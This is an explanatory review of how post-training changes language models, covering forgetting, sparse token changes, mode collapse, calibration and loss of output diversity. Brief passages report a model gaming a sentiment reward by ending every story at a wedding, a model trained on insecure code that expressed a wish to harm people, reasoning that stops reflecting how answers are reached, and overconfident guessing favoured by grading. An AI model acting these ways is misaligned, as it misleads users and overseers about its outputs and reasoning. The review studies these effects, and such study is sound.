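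*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that GRPO models moved less and forgot less than SFT models, but the link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains 27 percent of the variation, and a larger divergence didn't always go with more forgetting. KL divergence therefore seems to be a useful indicator of forgetting, but a less reliable one than the law that Shenfeld and colleagues propose would imply.

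Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the source of the text or the use of wrong answers explains the difference between GRPO and SFT. Training only on the model's own correct samples gave results like GRPO's, while SimPO, which learns from fixed sets of right and wrong answers, gave results like SFT's. The source of the text therefore mattered more than the use of wrong answers. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

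Shenfeld and colleagues give a proof that policy gradient methods end at the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. The proof treats training as a series of exact projections, which ordinary gradient steps don't complete. These steps drift towards the more common correct answers, leaving the policy somewhat further from the starting model than necessary. This fits their result on the image task, where SFT on labels designed to minimise divergence from the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

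### A few changed tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the next-token probabilities of RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of the base model. The team made this comparison at every position in the trained models' answers to AIME competition problems. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats.

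With SimpleRL, a fairly conservative GRPO recipe, the two models' predictions were almost identical at more than 98 percent of positions. With DAPO, which has a looser upper clipping limit and no KL penalty, the figure was above 83 percent. The larger differences were most common near the start of an answer and, to a lesser extent, near its end. An SFT version of the same base model differed from the base at many more positions.

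The team then generated answers with the base model, but took a token from the trained model wherever the two models' probabilities differed enough, up to a set number of times. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers.

| Problems and training | Base accuracy | Trained accuracy | Trained-model tokens needed to match the trained model | Base-model tokens needed to undo the gain |
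|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8% | 26% | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8% | 45% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5% | 13% | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5% | 32% | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

The figures are averages per answer and exclude swaps in which both models produced the same token. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive. The base model's substitutes mostly looked reasonable but led to worse solutions. The experiment doesn't show that the base model could have reached the higher accuracy alone, since the program needed the trained model to determine where to intervene and what to insert.

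*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar replacement experiment. The signed change in a token's log-probability identified the important tokens better than entropy or divergence did, and selecting tokens by this measure recovered the trained model's accuracy with the fewest replacements. The paper attributes the sparsity of the changes to the gradient, which acts mostly on improbable tokens.

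Reinforcement barely changes the probabilities of most tokens in a mathematical solution because they are nearly certain given the tokens before them. When training reinforces a sampled token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token at 0.99 and 0.80 for a token at 0.20. The same factor applies in SFT, but answers from another author contain more tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which would explain the denser changes.

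### How all three findings can hold

Tuning can greatly change the distribution over whole answers even if it changes the probabilities of only a few tokens in each. The KL divergence between the tuned and base models' distributions over answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers from the tuned model. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them contribute 0.5 nats each while the others are unaffected. The total is 10 nats, so a typical answer from the tuned model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the base model.

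Perplexity can rise noticeably for the same reason. If a tuned model matches its base model on 95 percent of the tokens in a newspaper but gives the other 5 percent a tenth of the probability the base model gave them, the average loss rises by 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.12 nats, which raises perplexity by 12 percent.

The studies also measured different things on different text. *Sparse but Critical* compared models on mathematical answers that the trained model wrote, while Li and colleagues used text written by people. Shenfeld and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy, which can stay the same even when a model's predictions get worse. For example, if a model's probability for the right option in a four-way question falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and the other three options share the rest equally, the loss on that question rises by 0.22 nats, but the score doesn't change because the right option still comes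 first.

The studies' starting points matter at least as much. Shenfeld and colleagues started with a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so their baseline included any damage from that stage. Li and colleagues compared models before and after the whole procedure. Since SFT caused more forgetting and denser changes in the later studies, it may be responsible for much of the lost prediction that Li and colleagues found. This is still a guess, because RLHF and RLVR also differ. A reward model that scores tone and wording can favor changes to tokens throughout an answer, while a verifier checks only the result.

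Measuring perplexity on the same documents after each training stage would show how much each stage contributes. Olmo 3 would suit this test because it has versions that skipped SFT.

### The simulator view

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post by a researcher who writes as janus, gives an influential account of a base model as a simulator and a prompt as a window onto all the worlds in which that text could occur. The first line of a story leaves the setting, the past and the characters' motives open. Each sample settles them differently, so the continuations quickly diverge and often contradict each other.

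janus found that text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, no longer behaved this way. Asked "Are bugs real?", it replied in nearly the same words every time that there is no single answer, often with more than 99 percent probability on each token. Asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of the reply about bugs, the model accommodated the change and then usually returned to the same ending. This looked more like the behaviour of an agent with a goal than that of a simulator, and janus asked whether it still made sense to call the model's outputs probabilities.

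In the post, janus originally blamed RLHF but later learned that OpenAI hadn't used it for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had apparently trained the model to imitate highly rated samples, a form of fine-tuning on selected answers. The observations therefore concern selection in a broad sense and can't show what reinforcement learning adds.

Tuning seems to do more than lower the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. If tuning only lowered the temperature, raising it again should restore the original variety. janus saw little difference at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense without first becoming more varied.

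For example, suppose the favoured token has a probability of 0.99, nine sensible alternatives have 0.001 each, and 10,000 absurd tokens share the last 0.001. At a temperature of 1.9, the favoured token has 30 percent, the alternatives together have 7 percent and the absurd tokens have 63 percent. A temperature setting also could not produce the changed rankings in the LAMBADA test.

### Conditioning, and what a token's probability means

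Under Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, a model that matched the tilted distribution would still predict text, but from a narrower class. The extreme confidence that janus saw would then come from overweighting the evidence that the text is good.

However, any tuned model that gives every text some probability is the tilted distribution for some reward, namely β log [π(y)/π₀(y)], the expression that DPO uses. The conditioning view is therefore testable only if we specify the reward in advance, for example as the one developers used in training.

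A contrary view holds that a tuned model's numbers have stopped being probabilities of anything in the world. They express how good a continuation is by the standards of the tuning, and only the base model's numbers say how likely it is. The tilted distribution lets us work out how far this is right. For a token t after some text s:

π\*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) · G(s, t) / G(s)

G is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the text from that point. The first factor measures how likely the token is, and the second measures how good its continuations tend to be.

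In the four-answer example, suppose answers A (reward 0) and D (reward 3) begin with "Yes", and B (reward 1) and C (reward 2) begin with "No". The base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55. At β = 1 the probability falls to 0.44, because A, which earns no reward, accounts for most of the base model's "Yes" answers. At β = 0.5 it rises to 0.67, because the lower β gives D's high reward more weight. Each tuned probability combines the base model's forecast with a score based on the rewards, so it is neither a forecast of what a person would write nor a pure score. Dividing it by the base model's probability isolates the score, so someone who needs both the forecast and the score has to keep both models.

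### An agent, or just a good answer

Others describe the tuned model as an agent that acts in a world of text and steers it towards reward. They argue that training reuses the parts of a predictor to build an optimiser, which makes the model less accurate at inferring how a text would really continue. For example, an early OpenAI model was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. At least once, it reached the wedding by ending the story with a section break and starting a new one. People who hold this view can accept the Bayesian mathematics. They see no sharp line between predicting and acting, and they prefer to call the model an agent because that draws attention to what it will do to reach high-reward text.

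A third group sees little damage. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's evidence supports it at 80 percent, the developer wants the model to answer "Probably" every time. A faithful simulator of human replies might answer "Yes" in 80 percent of samples and "No" in the rest. The consistent answer has no entropy, but it gives the user more information about the uncertainty. People who use base models often lower the temperature for the same reason. What janus saw on unfamiliar prompts may just be a learned tendency to give the most probable reply.

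This defence works well for questions of fact, but less well for random numbers. A reward model scores one completion at a time, so its scores can't favour giving 97 in only one answer out of a hundred. Training may eventually find a mixed strategy, but the reward doesn't lead there directly. Defenders of the intended-behaviour view accept this limitation and agree that some users, such as novelists, have good reason to want the original simulator.

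### Choosing a character

Some 2026 accounts apply the simulator view to the tuned model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the tuned model still predicts text, but it now predicts what the Assistant would say next. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

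Marks and colleagues draw their main evidence from cases where training generalises in unexpected ways. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also expressed a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common as tasks, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the model did not change in this broader way, since following such a request is little evidence of a person's character. Marks and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, as a human author would.

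Studies of internal activity support the same conclusion. Researchers at Anthropic identified a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the Assistant. They found a very similar direction in the base versions of several models, where it was associated with human roles such as therapist, consultant and coach. Li and colleagues found that the base model's internal state predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's internal state predicted the base model's text, as we would expect if the tuned model produces a subset of what the base model can.

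*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, argues that this picture suits SFT better than heavy reinforcement learning. Under heavy reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning can become hard to read and stop reflecting how it reaches its answers. No human character in the training data reasons that way, so training must do more than choose among characters. The post suggests that light reinforcement learning may select a persona and that heavier training moves beyond it, but it does not measure where the change would occur.

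### Observations that would separate the views

The conditioning view makes the most exact prediction, which researchers could test by drawing many samples from the reference model, reweighting them by the training reward, and comparing them with samples from the tuned model. Close agreement, including in the proportions of equally good answers, would support the view. The drift of common answers in gradient ascent is a reason to expect a mismatch, at least in training without a KL penalty.

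If post-training selects a character, its effects should appear mostly in the Assistant's replies. The tuned model should still predict a newspaper article, or the user's side of a conversation, about as well as its base model does. Li and colleagues found that prediction, measured by perplexity, got worse on ordinary documents too, which is evidence against a strict version of this claim. They also found that tuned models are far more confident on their own text than on human text, which supports the claim. A test that scored user turns and Assistant turns separately would be more informative than either result.

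An agent pursuing a particular ending might return to it after someone edited its reply halfway through, as janus did. A conditioned predictor would also return to that ending if nearly all good replies ended that way. A fair test therefore needs a control, such as the base model with a prompt full of replies in the same style. If the base model returned to the ending just as reliably, the tuned model's persistence would not be evidence of a goal.

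During heavy reinforcement learning, researchers could track the probability that the base model assigns to the tuned model's reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* found that even where the two models' predictions clearly differed, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 90 percent of the time with SimpleRL and more than 80 percent with DAPO. Those figures are consistent with the view that training selects among things the base model might have written. That view would begin to fail if the tuned model produced steadily more tokens that are very unlikely under the base model.

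## Does the tuned model still know how sure it is?

Users can also use a model's probabilities to judge which answers might be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives its chosen answers to multiple-choice questions a probability of 0.8, 80 percent of those answers are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always gives its answers a probability of 0.6 is better calibrated than one that is right 90 percent of the time and always certain.

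### Measuring confidence

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 22 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.15 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

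This model is right 67 percent of the time overall. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.67, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone find the mistakes. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about which answers are correct. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

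All three measures need a confidence for each answer. Researchers can read the token probabilities, ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs, or ask the model to state a number, such as "80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these signals aren't interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Most users see only the stated confidence.

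### Why a reward for correctness favours certainty

Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the model cannot tell which ones are the exceptions. As in the tea-and-coffee example, always giving the likelier answer earns more reward than matching the frequencies. Always answering "yes" is right 80 percent of the time, while answering "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" otherwise is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. But the frequency-matching policy has perfectly calibrated token probabilities, while the policy that always answers "yes" has an ECE of 0.20.

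Training that stops before the model is certain of one answer still sharpens the probabilities. For example, raising 0.8 and 0.2 to the power 2.5 gives 0.572 and 0.018, which become 0.97 and 0.03 after normalisation. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and normalises again, which restores 0.8 and 0.2.

The tilted distribution, the target of training with a KL penalty, has nearly the same effect. In the example, "yes" has an average reward of 0.8 and "no" an average of 0.2, so at β = 0.29 the target gives "yes" a probability of 0.97. Repeating the calculation for other yes-or-no questions shows how well a single temperature repairs the result:

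| Original probability of the likelier answer | In the tilted distribution, β = 0.29 | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.96 |

Adjusting the temperature isn't an exact repair, because tilting adds to the log odds while a temperature divides them. The repair also relies on the original probabilities being well calibrated and on training reaching its target.

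### Repair by temperature

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found something similar in a real model. They tested Anthropic language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but only when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

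Kadavath and colleagues then tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It appeared very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature can remove. The fix applies when the model chooses between a few letters. In open-ended text, janus found that a high temperature produces nonsense before it restores variety.

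OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the effect widely known. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterward.

Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, though they offer these as an illustration, not a full survey. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result. This would take little extra work for multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests, which already record which answers are right.

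### Confidence in words

Many developers don't give outsiders access to token probabilities, which makes stated confidence the practical alternative. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared it with the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In one version of the prompt, the model gave a single guess with a probability. In another it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. The ECE was:

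| Model and test | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in every row, and considering alternative answers usually improved calibration further. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2 70B Chat, and Claude 1 did worse on SciQ when it stated a probability for a single guess. Writing out reasoning first didn't improve calibration.

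The comparison somewhat disadvantages the sampling method, because if all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 1 and no temperature can lower it. This may help explain why GPT-4's sampled confidence still had an ECE of 0.165 on SciQ after Tian and colleagues fitted the best temperature. Stated confidence also improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of answers. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's sampled confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as its stated confidence did.

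### Reward models that prefer confident wording

A stated confidence is part of the answer, so a reward model scores it too. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence from 0 to 10 to answers from RewardBench, a standard test set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. When they compared two copies of the same answer with different stated confidences, reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair.

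In another test, the better answer had a confidence score of 0 to 3 and the worse answer had a score of 7 to 10. The reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores. Leng and colleagues note that preference data seldom contain confidence scores. The reward models therefore had little chance to learn to penalize wrong answers for high confidence.

Tuned models showed a corresponding bias toward high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues asked two supervised fine-tuned models, and versions of them trained further with PPO or DPO, to rate their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions. The supervised models used a wide range of numbers, while the later versions mostly used the top of the scale. In the main experiments, PPO generally raised accuracy but made stated confidence less well calibrated than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

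### How much comes from supervised fine-tuning?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached a different conclusion about token probabilities. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on example answers and then applied PPO. At each stage, they measured ECE on ordinary text, on the names of things in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

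SFT caused most of the loss of calibration. The loss was largest with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated, and smaller with conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' answers did less harm because they were more varied. Calibration usually got worse with each pass over the data. Three passes of PPO on the Alpaca model caused no significant further change.

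An important weakness of this result is that the PPO stage used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Zhu and colleagues found that LoRA prevented most of the damage during SFT, so it may also have protected the model during PPO. Their reward model also learned from GPT-4's rankings rather than people's. The experiment shows that SFT alone can harm calibration, but it doesn't conflict with the findings of Leng and colleagues, who started from supervised models and measured stated confidence.

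### Training against a verifier

A verifier that checks only the final answer has no bias towards confident wording, but its reward still favours certainty. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect of RLVR. On problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, every model they tested had an ECE above 0.3 before they applied any RLVR. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. This model had already been through post-training, so the starting point isn't a base model. The averages over five sets of mathematics problems were:

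| Stage and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO, token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| After GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Before GRPO, stated | 46.4% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| After GRPO, stated | 57.4% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence. They point out that ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, and they prefer a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This overconfidence error rose for token probabilities and fell for stated confidence. By their definition, it is part of ECE and can't be larger, yet they report an overconfidence error of 0.36 and an ECE of 0.25. They must have calculated it some other way,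 perhaps by averaging over only the overconfident bins.

Two other results give clearer evidence of harm. The model's average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell for both token-based and stated confidence. For stated confidence it was 0.53, barely better than chance. Rescaling all the scores the same way can't fix this, because it doesn't change their order.

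Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, a step that raises accuracy also raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two gradients conflict. However, the proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, while training also raises accuracy. If accuracy rises by ten percentage points and confidence by six, the gap between them shrinks by four. The conflict holds for a model that has stopped getting more accurate, but it doesn't imply that calibration error must grow throughout training.

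### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this matters because a well-fitted base model will unavoidably make some errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect such a model to make up at least 20 percent of birthdays. A later stage could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most grading discourages it. When a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

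"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most. Its argument is about tests, which influence what developers optimise for, but it applies even more directly to RLVR when a verifier's pass-or-fail score is the reward.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, illustrate the problem:

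| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute the extra correct answers to guessing. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60 percent chance loses 0.6. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. The best balance between answering and abstaining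 depends on the threshold, so if it were left unstated, no single model could be best for every penalty. They want to build this scoring into the main benchmarks, since they expect separate tests of hallucination to have little influence while the leading scoreboards still reward guesses.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Developers can also make the reward depend on the model's confidence. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in RLHF. In the first, they trained the reward model further so that it gave higher scores to high confidence on the better answer of a pair and to low confidence on the worse one. With Llama 3 8B on the GSM8K mathematics problems, this lowered ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary PPO.

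Their second method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, s, before scoring the answer, then compares the score, r, with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

If the average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 with a confidence of 0.2. The formula therefore penalises confident bad answers. But the reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so the highest expected reward always comes from stating either 0 or 1, even when the model's honest confidence is 0.7.

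The Brier score is the squared error between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It is lowest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 80 percent, stating 0.8 gives an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while stating 1 gives 0.20. Damani and colleagues introduced a method called RLCR in 2025, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains it. RLCR gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and subtracts the squared error in either case. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, earns p² on average, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

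In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, RLCR reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.14. They argue that this lowered accuracy, which was 56.5 percent with RLCR and 60.4 percent with GRPO. But just asking the GRPO model to state its confidence reduced its accuracy to 57.4 percent. RLCR was slightly more accurate than the GRPO model asked for its confidence on three of the five problem sets, and clearly less accurate only on the two from AIME, a harder competition.

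Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, separates the goals of correctness and calibration. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration changes only those of the confidence tokens. The target for the stated confidence is a weighted average of the answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the share of correct answers in its group. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8 percent with an ECE of 0.13. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and ECE doubled to 0.26. This is better evidence for separating the goals than the comparison with RLCR. On three coding tests, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and lowered average ECE from 0.29 to 0.18.

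DCPO's reward could still favour overconfidence, because it penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. If the target were only the answer's own result and the answer had an 80 percent chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.32 for stating 0.8 and 0.20 for stating 1. These are the error rates of the two policies in the yes-or-no example, and the reward again favours certainty. Including the group's accuracy in the target reduces this bias without removing it. If the answer's result and the group's accuracy have equal weight and six of eight answers are correct, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones then gets the lowest average penalty by stating 0.875, although its accuracy is 0.75.

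*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of rewards, some designed to favour overconfidence and others underconfidence. The trained models tended to show the bias their reward was designed to favour.

Even a good scoring rule can fail if the model always states nearly the same confidence, because training then has few alternatives to compare. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and, before reinforcement learning, adds a supervised stage that teaches the model to state a wider range of confidences, with targets based on its own sampled answers. The paper reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning as well as with its final answer.

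*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) introduces CREDO, a method that calculates confidence directly from the model and trains that calculation by ordinary gradient descent. It avoids sampled confidence numbers because they add noise to the gradient. The paper reports that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared on mathematics and code.

Kadavath and colleagues tried a related approach in 2022. They added an output to a language model and trained it to predict whether the model could answer a question, using 30 sampled answers per question. After training on trivia, its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion. Training on all four kinds of task helped, but predictions on GSM8K, which was not used in training, changed from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

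## How much variety is lost, and at which stage?

Mode collapse is when a model's answers concentrate on a few kinds, though many would be acceptable. A 2022 forum post by janus on text-davinci-002 made the term popular for language models. In it, janus blamed RLHF, and many readers repeated the claim before janus learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for that model. janus then took RLHF out of the title and apologised for helping to spread the error.

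A follow-up forum post compared text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, with text-davinci-002 and the base model behind both. Text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97 when asked for a random number, but text-davinci-003 didn't. Across several such prompts, the base model didn't consistently have the highest entropy, and on one it had the lowest of the three. The post concluded that RLHF had no special tendency to cause collapse. One commenter objected that the entropy of a single token misses the sameness that readers notice, since a model can vary the wording of each sentence and still end every story at a wedding. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003 much harder than text-davinci-002 to steer away from cheerful, conventional verse.

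In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared whole answers from RLHF and SFT models on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better but gave much less varied answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) recounts that variety fell both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts. Other papers it cites trace the loss to DPO in storytelling, the reward stage in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as well as the method, and they designed a comparison to examine both.

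### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all trained from the same base model. The Think line begins with SFT on about 2.3 million answers with written reasoning, generated by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR follow. The Instruct line goes through the same three stages, but its SFT examples come from more sources and leave out the reasoning. In the RL-Zero line, developers applied RLVR directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

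The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before comparing them. They used four measures:

| Measure | What it compares | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | Distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length | Higher means more varied wording |
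| SBERT distance | Vectors that represent each answer's meaning | 0 for the same meaning, near 1 for unrelated answers |
| NLI score | Whether answers imply or contradict each other | Near 0 for agreement, above 1 for contradiction |
| Vendi score | The same vectors as SBERT distance | Effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16 |

The next table gives the change in SBERT distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks:

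| Training line | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row does not show that the model's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Think SFT cut variety to 38 percent of the base level, and Instruct SFT, which used broader examples, raised it to 62 percent. DPO then lowered it to 39 percent, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 34 percent.

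DPO also had a larger effect in the Instruct line than in the Think line. It removed 23 of the Instruct model's remaining 62 points (37 percent), but only 4 of the Think model's 38 (11 percent). Karouzos and colleagues explain that DPO has little left to suppress when a model's answers are already alike. The two lines also used somewhat different preference pairs, so the similarity of the answers before DPO may not be the only cause.

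Reinforcement learning has a small effect on variety on average, but a large effect on some tasks. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this stage alone reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's. The Think model's answers became slightly more varied on most tasks, especially code and summaries.

The finished Think and Instruct models had Vendi scores of about 1.8, down from 3.4 for the base model. A score near 2 can come from two distinct answers or from slight variations on one. If 16 answers form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the score is 2 and the average SBERT distance is 0.53. If every pair of answers is 0.12 apart, the score is 1.9. The measured average distances were 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, which fits slight variations better than two groups.

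On story prompts, the Think model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. Its EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in EAD may reflect a weakness of the base model, since base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on token-level and whole-answer variety. This helps explain why the results of the forum test and of Kirk and colleagues could differ without either being wrong.

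### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers that few users would miss. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated SBERT distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all answers and once for correct answers only. For example, if the distance fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.22 to 0.10 among correct ones, the drop among correct answers (0.12) would be 60 percent of the total drop (0.20). By this method, 60 percent of the loss would be real narrowing and the rest would come from removing errors.

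| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

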